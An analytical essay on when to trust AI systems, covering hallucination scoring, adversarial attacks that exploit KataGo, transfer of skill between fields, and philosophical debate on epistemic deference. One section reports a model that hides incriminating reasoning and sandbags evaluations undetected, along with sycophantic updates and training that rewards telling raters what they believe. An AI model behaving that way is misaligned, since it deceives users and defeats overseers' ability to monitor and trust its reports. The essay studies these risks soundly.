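The most knowledgeable model does not necessarily make the fewest errors. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the published description, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 68% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Excluding partial answers, about 24% of Fable 5.1's definite answers on this test were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. The questions are deliberately hard, so neither figure is an error rate for everyday use.

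Even this benchmark is fairly tolerant of guessing. Its net score deducts one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever a model has more than a 50% chance of being right. Raising that threshold to 90% requires a 9-point penalty, which would lower Carbon's score to about 18 and Fable 5.1's to about −130. Both models might have abstained more often if the instructions had announced that penalty, so these figures don't show how they would perform under it. But they show that the choice of penalty can matter more than a difference of nine percentage points in knowledge.

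### Blind spots

A model that guesses may have some sign that it is unsure, but systems also fail in areas where their record is excellent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go and far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

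Amateurs could beat the attacking program at Go. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but this one learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's neural network to predict its replies. This let the program specialise in KataGo's mistakes.

The attacker's first strategy worked on KataGo when KataGo was playing without looking ahead. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker steered KataGo into positions where it passed too early, then passed as well and won under the scoring rules used. The strategy won 99.9% of games, and learning it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

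Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could lose it the game, and trained a new attacker against the patched version. The attacker found a second weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and letting them all be captured, a serious blunder that a strong human player would not be expected to make. The new attacker won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without look-ahead, and 95.7% when it could search 4,096 positions per move. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of games against the original version searching ten million positions per move.

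Human experts could learn the trick with rings and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The rule about passing blocked only the trick it was written for, and training KataGo further on games against the ring attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Go is competitive, so a program that has played vast numbers of games against itself should already have encountered most of its weaknesses. Its failure is therefore stronger evidence about other systems than a failure in a less competitive task would be. But the attackers had a copy of the program to practise on and were looking for its worst mistakes, so their 97% win rate is very little evidence of how often KataGo blunders in ordinary games.

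A person can also find a weak spot by accident. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The question may be rare in the training text, and some models may answer it wrongly. The patient's question about her unusual pair of prescriptions may be another case.

### Small errors over many steps

AI systems increasingly carry out long tasks, in which one mistake can spoil the result. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all n steps are right is 0.99^n, which is 90% for ten steps and 37% for 100. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth therefore allows a task about ten times as long for the same risk.

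Real errors are seldom independent. They may cluster, as when a system completely misunderstands one task and makes no mistakes in the next, so that more tasks finish without error than the formula predicts. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. If a system checks its own work and fixes nine errors out of ten, its accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%. In a mathematical proof, though, a single uncorrected error can invalidate the argument.

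Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models from six companies on invented financial records. Each question required two to five linked look-ups. To decide whether a fund may buy more of an asset, for instance, an analyst has to find the version of the fund's rules in force on the relevant date, then the clause on concentration, then the fund's current value in a separate report. When the models received only the relevant documents, all six answered every two-step question correctly, but their accuracy on five-step questions ranged from 55% to 86%. With irrelevant documents mixed in, the range fell to 38% to 71%.

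This decline is steeper than independent errors would produce. Three of the models scored 67% on the five-step questions when given only the relevant documents. If every look-up were equally reliable, that score would mean each look-up succeeded about 92% of the time, and the models would have answered only about 85% of the two-step questions correctly. Longer questions probably contained harder steps or required the models to combine more information. The evidence is also limited. The paper's only author, Sánchez, works for a company. He used just seven five-step questions, which each model attempted three times, and his own audit found that some of the conclusions depended on how the grading program treated the answers. The results support the general worry about long tasks but don't give a reliable rate of decline.

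### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues cite several works that argue hallucination is inevitable, including a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues. Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another will stop or run forever suggests one way to reach this conclusion. A system that had to answer "yes" or "no" to every such question would get some wrong, however capable it was.

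A system does not have to answer every question. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple one that combines a calculator with a database of questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" It answers what it can and otherwise says "I don't know", so it never hallucinates. Turing's proof is consistent with this, because a program that may abstain can be right every time it does answer. The result about pretraining is consistent with it too. That result applies to models whose probabilities match their training text, and developers can move a model away from that match in post-training.

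The reply shows only that hallucination is not inevitable for every possible system, and an error-free system may know very little. In an earlier set of AA-Omniscience results, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can achieve such a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. According to Kalai and colleagues, other theorists have shown that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

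It is also unclear how far these theorems apply to a system that makes discoveries. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, points out that the 2024 framework on which Kalai and colleagues built counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training documents can produce it. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors, whereas in practice models also repeat mistakes they have read.

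A system must also recognise when to abstain. This is easy for the database, which either contains an entry or doesn't, but a system with a blind spot may have no sign that it should abstain. Better scoring could discourage a model from guessing birthdays, because the model can have some indication that it is guessing. It would do much less to prevent a mistake like KataGo's.

### Why rarer errors can be harder to notice

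Suppose a pharmacist checks 20 of an AI system's answers. If one answer in ten is wrong, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If one in 1,000 is wrong, her chance is 2%, and she would have to check about 3,000 answers to raise it to 95%. So a user who has never found an error may have learned only that the system's errors are not very common.

The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise, because developers can most easily correct the mistakes that they and their testers notice. Suppose an early version makes 100 errors per 1,000 answers, 90 obvious and 10 subtle, and a later version makes 2 obvious errors and 8 subtle ones. The later version makes a tenth as many errors, but the share that are subtle has grown from 10% to 80%. Someone who catches only the obvious errors would now miss most of them.

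A checker's own mistakes also matter more as the system becomes more accurate. Suppose a pharmacist spots 90% of wrong answers but also objects to 2% of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, she raises 90 justified objections and 18 mistaken ones. If only one is wrong, she raises about 20 mistaken objections and at most one justified one. If she learns that the system is usually right when they disagree, she may dismiss her own objection when it is justified.

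A more accurate system is still an improvement if people keep checking it where errors could cause serious harm. If they stop, the gain can disappear. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and a pharmacist catches 90 of them, so 10 reach her patients. If a new system makes only 10 errors in the same number of answers but she stops checking, 10 errors still reach her patients.

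## Whether success in one field is evidence about another

The woman with the two prescriptions can't check what her AI system told her, but she may feel reassured about the antifungal because she has read that the same system solves research-level mathematics problems. People reason this way about each other too, as when they ask a famous physicist about politics. Arguments for deferring to AI systems without checking often rely on track records, so it matters how well success on one kind of question predicts success on another.

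### Uneven scores within one model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for the company's flagship model, includes a long table of test results. These are some of them, with the scores of two models from its competitor Anthropic:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
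| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 58.1% | 56.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% | 63.6% |
| GeneBench Pro | 37.1% | | |

FrontierMath Tier 4 has about 40 research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Humanity's Last Exam has questions written by specialists in subjects from mathematics to classics. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, HealthBench Professional covers medical work, and GeneBench Pro covers genetics.

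Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, so the gap between 98% and 57% does not show that Astra is much worse at the humanities than at mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam was built from questions that the AI models of the time got wrong, so scores were low from the start by design. A large share of its questions are mathematical, and some of the official answers may be wrong.

Comparing several models on the same questions avoids this problem. Opus 5 solved about ten fewer FrontierMath problems than Astra, yet scored six points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. If success in mathematics carried over completely, the models would rank in the same order on both tests. However, OpenAI compiled the table itself, and small differences in how testers run a model can change its score. Anthropic and Google have since announced newer models, so the order may have changed.

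### Where expertise can develop

Some experienced professionals have excellent judgement, while others only think they do. Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt sure of his predictions even after statistics showed that they were almost worthless. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that observable signs reliably indicate what will happen next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback.

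Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, because the infection showed early signs and the nurses had seen many sick infants. Stock pickers meet neither, because other traders have already acted on any public sign that a price will rise.

Kahneman and Klein also discuss a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found expertise among astronomers, chess masters and livestock judges, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were in both groups. Auditors, for instance, may judge unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill within a profession "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule. A good record in medicine as a whole is therefore not much use to a patient with an unusual question.

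The table below roughly sorts some familiar tasks by the two conditions. Kahneman and Klein discuss only medicine, share prices and long-term political forecasts, so the other rows extend their idea.

| Task | Regular patterns | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a mathematics problem with a known answer | Strong | Immediate and clear |
| Fixing a program that has good automatic tests | Strong | Immediate and mostly clear |
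| Diagnosing a common illness | Fairly strong | Often clear within days or weeks |
| Judging a rare drug combination | Probably strong | Sparse, because few patients take it |
| Dating a historical document | Fairly strong | Occasional, when new evidence turns up |
| Explaining why an empire fell | Disputed | Almost none |
| Predicting what a national policy will do | Weak | Slow and ambiguous |
| Picking shares | Almost none | Prompt, but mostly luck |

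Kahneman and Klein were writing about human intuition, so their conditions need some adjustment for machines. Any learner needs regularity, because without it there is nothing to learn. But an AI system can get feedback from outcomes that people have already recorded, and it can practise far more than a person could in a lifetime.

Machines can also do better than people where patterns are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians with simple formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. They still made many mistakes, but they applied weak evidence consistently, which people find hard. Similarly, an AI system could predict the effects of policies better than any human forecaster and still predict them poorly.

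### Why cheap checking favours some fields

Much recent training of AI systems artificially reproduces the feedback condition. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the kind of reasoning behind the successful attempts more likely. The model can repeat this over thousands of problems without anyone reading its work. Coding allows much the same procedure, because a program can test the model's code.

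No program can mark an essay on the causes of the First World War in this way. If a historian needed half an hour per essay, marking 1,000 would take 500 hours, and a second historian might disagree with the marks. For policy, even unlimited expert time would not be enough, because a city that caps rents has to wait years for the results, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the cap.

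Developers can instead ask people, or another AI model, to rate such answers. This feedback is prompt but may be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues to check his intuitions about which of them would soon develop typhoid. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and seemed to be right. Raters who prefer confident essays could similarly train a model to be confident and then take its confidence as a sign of skill.

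Models are therefore likely to improve fastest in fields where answers are easy to check, unless developers spend heavily on the other fields. Users also have the least need to take an answer on trust in these easily checked fields.

Skills gained from mathematics might still help elsewhere. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning. They found that most of those that succeeded in mathematics failed to carry their gains into other areas. They then ran a controlled experiment on one fairly small model, Qwen3-14B-Base, training one copy in mathematics by reinforcement learning and another by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions.

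Both copies improved greatly at mathematics, from an average of 27.7% to 53.8% with reinforcement learning and to 49.8% with imitation. But on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1% with imitation. Someone who saw only the mathematics scores would have thought the two copies nearly equal.

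Even the better method, reinforcement learning, raised the score on HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, only from 37.6% to 40.2%. Imitation lowered it to 34.8%. Leading models in 2026 are much larger and are trained on many subjects at once, so they may not show the same pattern. But the experiment shows that how training in mathematics affects other skills depends on the training method, which users rarely know.

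A field's name may also be a poor guide to which skills transfer. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) trained five models on worked solutions that shared either a topic or a method of reasoning with the target problems. If the targets were probability problems solved by double counting, for example, the training solutions could come from either other probability problems or combinatorics problems solved by double counting. Sharing a method helped more than sharing a topic in all 40 comparisons. The experiment covered only mathematics, but if the result extends to other fields, success at proofs would be better evidence of skill with tightly argued points of tax law than of skill at weighing unreliable witnesses.

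### Epistemic trespassing

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it didn't have these effects. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks expertise. He argues that such trespassing is common because many questions draw on several fields, and that experts who notice they are doing it should usually become less confident.

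Ballantyne defines expertise as having enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. A trespasser may lack either or both. Some trespassers reply that their skills transfer, but he thinks they seldom have good grounds for saying so. In experiments, small changes of subject or setting can stop people from applying what they know. People also apply methods where they don't belong. When researchers told middle school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number.

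In Ballantyne's view, a good record in one field isn't enough to show competence in another. If a classical pianist who has never studied jazz claims to play it like Oscar Peterson, listeners should want to hear him play jazz before they believe him.

Pauling's years in chemistry left him less time for medicine, but an AI system trained on text from every field can read the literature of both. It may therefore have most of a field's written evidence, but not necessarily the skill to interpret it. This matches one of Ballantyne's three cases, in which experts have another field's evidence but lack its skills. The system will also lack whatever specialists know but have never written down.

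The system may have an advantage over human specialists on questions that cross several fields. The woman's question involves pharmacology, cardiology and her own medical history, and few specialists know the first two equally well. Ballantyne suggests that people facing such questions should work with colleagues from the other fields. A system that has read the literature in all the relevant fields might do part of what those colleagues would do, if it can tell which considerations matter.

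In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley defend trespassers more often than Ballantyne does, but they add that trespassers need a refined sense of how and to whom to defer, as well as the relevant skills and evidence. That sense involves taking a field's existing debates very seriously. An AI system might meet this standard on a historical question by explaining what specialists dispute and giving their main reasons. It would fail if it settled the dispute with an argument the specialists had already considered and rejected.

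Ballantyne's point about the pianist applies almost unchanged to AI systems. Once testers have scored a system on medical questions, its record in mathematics matters much less for judging its medical ability.

### What 300 clean checks show

Suppose a pharmacist picks 300 of the system's answers about drugs at random, checks them carefully and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, and errors are independent, the chance of this happening is

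(1 − p)³⁰⁰

At an error rate of 1%, the chance of a clean result is 4.9%. A higher error rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the pharmacist can put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that this method sets the limit too low at most one time in 20. For n clean checks, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If the pharmacist had found one error, the limit would be about 1.6%. The limit also depends on the quality of the checks. If she notices only half of all errors, finding none puts the limit at about 2%.

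It also applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the 300. Suppose 15 of them, or 5%, concerned rare interactions like the woman's. The record for those consists of 15 clean checks, and the same formula gives

1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%

So the clean record is compatible with an error rate of up to about 18% on her kind of question. To lower that limit to 1%, the pharmacist would have to check 300 questions about rare interactions without finding an error.

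The overall error rate can also change when the system doesn't. Imagine that it gets 0.1% of common questions and 15% of rare ones wrong. With 5% rare questions, its overall error rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 15% ≈ 0.8%

If a specialist heart clinic starts using the system and half of the questions are rare ones, the error rate rises to about 7.6%. The error rate can also rise with ordinary users, because they have most reason to consult the system on questions they couldn't settle themselves, and those may be harder than the test questions.

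Such weak spots can be hard to see from outside. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI's uneven performance, a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a good answer into a bad one. Testers can separately check a known category, such as rare interactions, but the weak spot may be in a category they haven't thought of.

The calculation doesn't help with a different field. If all 300 questions were about mathematics, the number of checks on history is zero, and (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 whatever p is, so the record is compatible with any error rate on history questions, including 100%. Anyone who draws a conclusion about history from it needs some other reason to think that performance in the two fields is connected.

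### The case for a general ability

Models that do better than others on one test usually do better on other tests too, which is a reason to treat success in one field as evidence about another. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined the scores of leading models on 12 benchmarks in July 2026 and found that every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. Zhu used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, to explain why scores rise and fall together. In a three-factor analysis of 96 model configurations, one factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

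Zhu also tried to predict scores on four benchmarks of professional work and tool use. The average of a model's scores on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the one left out. So if a model is far ahead of its rivals on most tests, there is good reason to expect it to be ahead on another.

But if every model makes serious mistakes on a task, the best general model may make the fewest and still be unsafe to rely on. Astra has the highest HealthBench Professional score in OpenAI's table, and that score is 63.4%. The correlations also come only from tasks that somebody has found a way to score, which leaves out most policy advice.

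Some of the pattern may be due to differences in release date. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so a sample of old and new models will show strong correlations between skills even if those skills don't otherwise go together. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to establish the size of the fall. The adjusted figure is more relevant to someone choosing between models released at about the same time.

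Krakauer (2026) suggests in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has weakened as developers have turned to models specialised in reasoning. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that the later group contained only four models. Zhu found 79% in a larger and more recent sample, but used different benchmarks and mixed models of different ages.

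Goldman's ratio for weighing an expert's endorsement can also show why success in mathematics may be only weak evidence of reliability in history. Suppose that 90% of systems that give reliable historical advice are excellent at mathematics, and so are 60% of the rest. Excellence in mathematics then multiplies the odds that a system's historical advice is reliable by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises an even chance to 60%. As more systems of both kinds become excellent at mathematics, the ratio approaches 1 and the evidence loses its value. Failure at easy mathematics would then be more informative than success at hard mathematics.

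### Measuring how much carries over

Researchers could replace invented figures like these with measured ones. They would collect the results of many AI systems in many fields, including history, medicine and policy, and try to predict the results in each field from those in the others. Zhu's method hides only one benchmark at a time, so one medical exam can help to predict another. A stricter version would hide all of a field's tests at once, but Zhu did not run it for the professional benchmarks.

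Researchers should test how well a system's results in one field predict its error rate in another, because a patient needs to know how often the system is wrong and can learn little about that from its rank. The test questions should resemble those that users ask, and researchers should report results for common and rare questions separately. They should also compare systems released at about the same time, and include enough of them to show how often a system that is excellent in mathematics does badly in other fields.

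The hardest part is marking answers in fields without an answer key, where a system's stated confidence is also hard to check. For history, several specialists could mark each answer without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it, and their disagreements would show how precise the marks can be. For policy, researchers could ask systems to predict measurable effects, such as the change in rents two years after a cap, and wait for the results. By then developers will probably have replaced the systems, so researchers would also have to test whether their findings hold for the next generation.

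## The argument for deferring without checking, premise by premise

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a principle of epistemic deference, which holds that humanity should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs would be more likely to be true than ours. He had in mind a machine far beyond any human, but the same reasoning would apply to any system more reliable than the person consulting it.

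Philosophers make a similar case for deferring to people. Joseph Raz developed it to explain political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it from actions to beliefs. Jäger (2022) calls it the track-record argument in *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate. A layperson who always follows an adviser with a better record makes mistakes only as often as the adviser does. Raz concluded that she can reach the adviser's level only by replacing her judgement entirely with the adviser's.

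Applied to an AI system, the argument has three premises:

1. The system is more reliable than the user on this question.
2. It reports what it has concluded.
3. Mixing in the user's own judgement makes the result less accurate.

The conclusion is that the user should adopt the system's answer.

Zagzebski (2014) holds in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her other reasons instead of adding to them, a view called preemption. On the rival total-evidence view, the authority's conclusion is one strong reason, which she weighs with any others she has.

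The first premise requires the system to have a good record on questions like the one at hand, because success in other fields is weak evidence that it will be right about these. The system must also be much more reliable than the person deferring to it. In Jäger's example, someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

### Does the system report what it has concluded?

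Zagzebski accepts that objects such as GPS navigation systems can be authorities. A GPS system displays the route it has calculated, so the second premise is obvious in its case. But training can change what a language model writes without changing what it can work out.

Imagine that developers train a model on 1,000 drug questions and a pharmacist, who is right about 990 of them, marks its answers. A model that always gives the correct answer gets 990 marks, while one that works out the correct answer but writes whatever the pharmacist will believe gets all 1,000, so training slightly favours the second model. She can't tell from her marks that it is doing this, because the two models differ only on the questions she gets wrong.

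AI researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out "eliciting latent knowledge". Making the model more capable doesn't solve the problem, since it may also get better at predicting what the pharmacist will accept. An answer key that didn't depend on her opinion would help, but nobody has one for many of the questions where a superhuman answer would be most useful.

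Developers can look for differences between what a model concludes and what it reports by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, but this check is becoming less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught.

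These results mostly show what Astra can do when someone instructs it to hide its behaviour. OpenAI also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. So Astra may be less inclined than Sol to mislead people, but outsiders would find it harder to tell if it did.

Flattery is a more ordinary way for the second premise to fail. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model too agreeable. The company later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The incident shows that a developer can release a flattering model without noticing, though one case doesn't show how often current models flatter people.

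The effect on a user can be large even when the system's conclusions are good. Suppose that an AI system reaches the right conclusion on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a user on 70%, that their errors are independent, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. Out of 1,000 questions, the results would be:

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 665 | 285 |
| AI wrong | 35 | 15 |

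The user and the system agree on 680 questions, and 98% of those shared answers are right. Suppose the user mentions her own view when she asks, and the system adopts her answer in half of the 320 cases where its conclusion differs from hers. It then appears to agree with her on 840 questions, but only 81% of the shared answers are right. Its overall accuracy falls from 95% to 82.5%.

When this system contradicts her, it is still right 89% of the time, so its disagreement is better evidence than its agreement. She could avoid the problem by asking a neutral question before giving her opinion, because a question like "These two are safe together, aren't they?" reveals the answer she hopes for.

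### Does the user's own judgement lower accuracy?

If the system is honest, the same table can test the third premise. When the user and the AI disagree, the AI is right in 285 of 320 cases, or 89%. A user who always adopts its answer gets 950 of the 1,000 questions right. If she always keeps her own, she gets 700, and if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she gets 825 on average. Siding with herself in some disagreements lowers her accuracy unless she can tell which 35 she is right about.

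This supports Raz's argument for choosing an answer, but the user also has to decide how confident to be in it. If she replaces her own reasons completely, she should be 95% confident whether or not she expected the AI's answer. If she takes her own view into account, she should be 98% confident when she and the AI agree and 89% confident when they disagree. If the decision requires 95% confidence, she can then act when they agree but should look for more evidence when they disagree.

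Arnon Keren, who also defends a form of preemption, raised a related objection to Raz's version of the argument, which was about buying and selling shares. An investor must either sell or not sell, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement, which in some disagreements may be better than following the expert. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, so a layperson still does best by believing what the expert believes and suspending judgement when the expert does. In the example above, though, the AI has no information about the user's disagreement, so it can't take that into account when deciding whether to suspend judgement.

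The value of the user's judgement depends on how reliable she is on the particular question. With the AI still at 95%, the figures are:

| User's reliability | AI right when they disagree | AI right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 70% | 89% | 98% |
| 90% | 68% | 99% |
| 95% | 50% | 99.7% |
| 98% | 28% | 99.9% |

A user who is only guessing adds no evidence, so preemption and the total-evidence view give the same result. The last row could apply to someone with local knowledge. If the woman with the heart-rhythm tablet had taken the antifungal before and fainted each time, she might be 98% reliable on whether the combination is safe for her. If the AI then told her it was safe, it would have only a 28% chance of being right.

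A defender of preemption can answer that the first premise is false in this case, because the AI is not more reliable than she is on this question. Constantin and Grundmann make a similar move. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. They say that the question is now outside the astronomer's area of authority, because the layperson's method is at least as good. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose authority when the layperson looks up and does see the comet, which is odd.

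With only two independent sources and a yes-or-no choice, it makes little difference who is right about the comet, because both views lead to accepting the answer of whichever source is more reliable on the question. The views diverge when there are more sources. For example, if a pharmacist and a cardiologist are each right 85% of the time, independently of each other and of the AI, and both disagree with it, the AI's chance of being right falls to 37%. The two together should then override the AI, though neither should alone.

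People can also overestimate their local knowledge. Take 100 disagreements in which a user feels sure that she knows better than the AI. If she really is 98% reliable, she is right in 72 of them and the AI is right in 28. But if she is only 70% reliable, she is right in 11 and the AI in 89. Overriding the AI improves her accuracy only if she really is 98% reliable in at least 64% of these disagreements. Someone who often mistakes a hunch for knowledge would do better to always defer.

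Jäger recounts an example from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who carefully planned a long flight as a trainee pilot. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called the plan nonsense and told him to fly thousands of feet lower on a different course, without giving reasons. Bocheński couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his calculations, but eventually obeyed. A user who disagrees with an AI system often can't tell whether it has taken their reasoning into account either.

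The calculations also assume that the user and the AI make independent errors. If both learned from the same outdated reference work, the user might share 40 of the AI's 50 errors instead of 15. The AI would then be right 96% of the time when they disagree and 95% when they agree, so her own opinion would barely help her decide whether to trust the AI's answer. Defenders of preemption warn that a layperson who adds her own reasons to an authority's may be counting the same evidence twice. Jäger finds it unclear how to spell out this objection, but one way is to appeal to shared errors.

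### Lange's objections and conditions

Lange argues for a total-evidence view of deference to AI. He claims that three objections to preemption raised in the debate about human authorities are each stronger when applied to AI.

His first objection is that an authority may not have considered everything the layperson knows. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already taken their reasons into account, and so defer to it more than they would to a person. Lange gives no measurements of this effect. The effect would be most dangerous for the woman who had fainted, because the system could know about the fainting only if she had told it.

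Lange also worries that people can become trapped in a community with bad authorities. Someone raised among extremists may sincerely judge that their leaders are the best guides to the truth. AI systems could make such a trap harder to notice by shaping what their users see and believe. Jäger points out that this objection fails if "authority" means a source that really is more reliable, since the extremists' leaders are not. In practice, people would still have to pick the right authority.

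The third objection is that preemption makes people give up good reasons and get nothing in return. A doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan mattered has replaced her medical reasoning with a verdict without reasons. Zagzebski does not require people to ignore their own reasons, but Jäger reports doubts about whether anyone can keep a good reason in mind without using it. Zagzebski agrees that the psychology of preemption needs closer study.

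This objection is most convincing when the person wants to understand the subject. Jäger notes that teachers typically want pupils to see where their reasoning goes wrong, not simply replace it with the teacher's conclusion. A patient who only wants to know whether two drugs are safe together loses less by accepting an answer.

Lange proposes that users should normally defer to an AI system that has earned authority, but should withhold or reconsider their deference under any of four conditions:

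- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which testers have validated the system.
- **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange thinks this would keep professionals' skills in use, because they would have to keep watching for these conditions. It also gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on ethics or politics, since someone has to notice when the conditions apply. He expects few current systems to earn such authority, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

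Under Lange's rule, the user should defer when none of the conditions applies, so in everyday use the rule resembles preemption with exceptions. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, reaches the same position by starting from preemption. He defends a restricted form of it in which laypeople may rationally disagree with authorities only in a limited range of cases.

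Lange's third condition may also be too narrow. The pharmacist and the cardiologist in the earlier example each make three times as many errors as the AI, so neither is clearly "comparably reliable". Their combined disagreement should still change the user's mind, and a rule about weighing all the evidence ought to allow that.

### Could a novice recognise these conditions?

*Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, an article about how laypeople judge experts, distinguishes being able to identify an expert from being able to tell when an expert's judgement is authoritative. The woman might have good reason to regard her AI system as an expert on drugs and still not know whether its judgement is authoritative on her unusual combination.

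To spot a domain mismatch, she would need to know which kinds of questions testers had put to the system. A developer could publish this, but a label such as "validated for medication advice" wouldn't show whether the test included rare interactions. She also usually can't find evidence of bias or recurring errors herself, because a single user sees too few answers to notice a rare fault. For both conditions, she depends on others to test the system and publish what they find.

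Disagreement is easier to notice. She can ask her pharmacist, though she may not know how the pharmacist's reliability compares with the system's. A second AI system would be quicker to consult, but its agreement should not reassure her much if it shares the first one's errors.

She is best placed to recognise the fourth condition because she knows her own history and what she has told the system, though she may not know which parts of her history matter. Lange suggests giving the system any new information and asking for an updated assessment, but if the answer changes, flattery could be the reason. She could reduce that risk by starting a new conversation and listing the fainting among the other facts, without saying what she thinks it means.

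Laypeople can also make some general checks that require no medical knowledge. Jäger describes Grundmann's suggestion that they can reject a claim if other authorities disagree, if the reasoning contains a logical mistake, or if the claim implies something that another discipline shows to be false. Zagzebski discusses a doctor who used to give sensible advice but one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority.

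Such checks catch gross errors but would miss a wrong dose that looks reasonable. They also become harder to apply as a system's knowledge further exceeds people's. A superhuman system might sometimes give correct advice that sounds absurd to people, and a user who rejected everything that sounded absurd would lose some of the benefit of consulting it.

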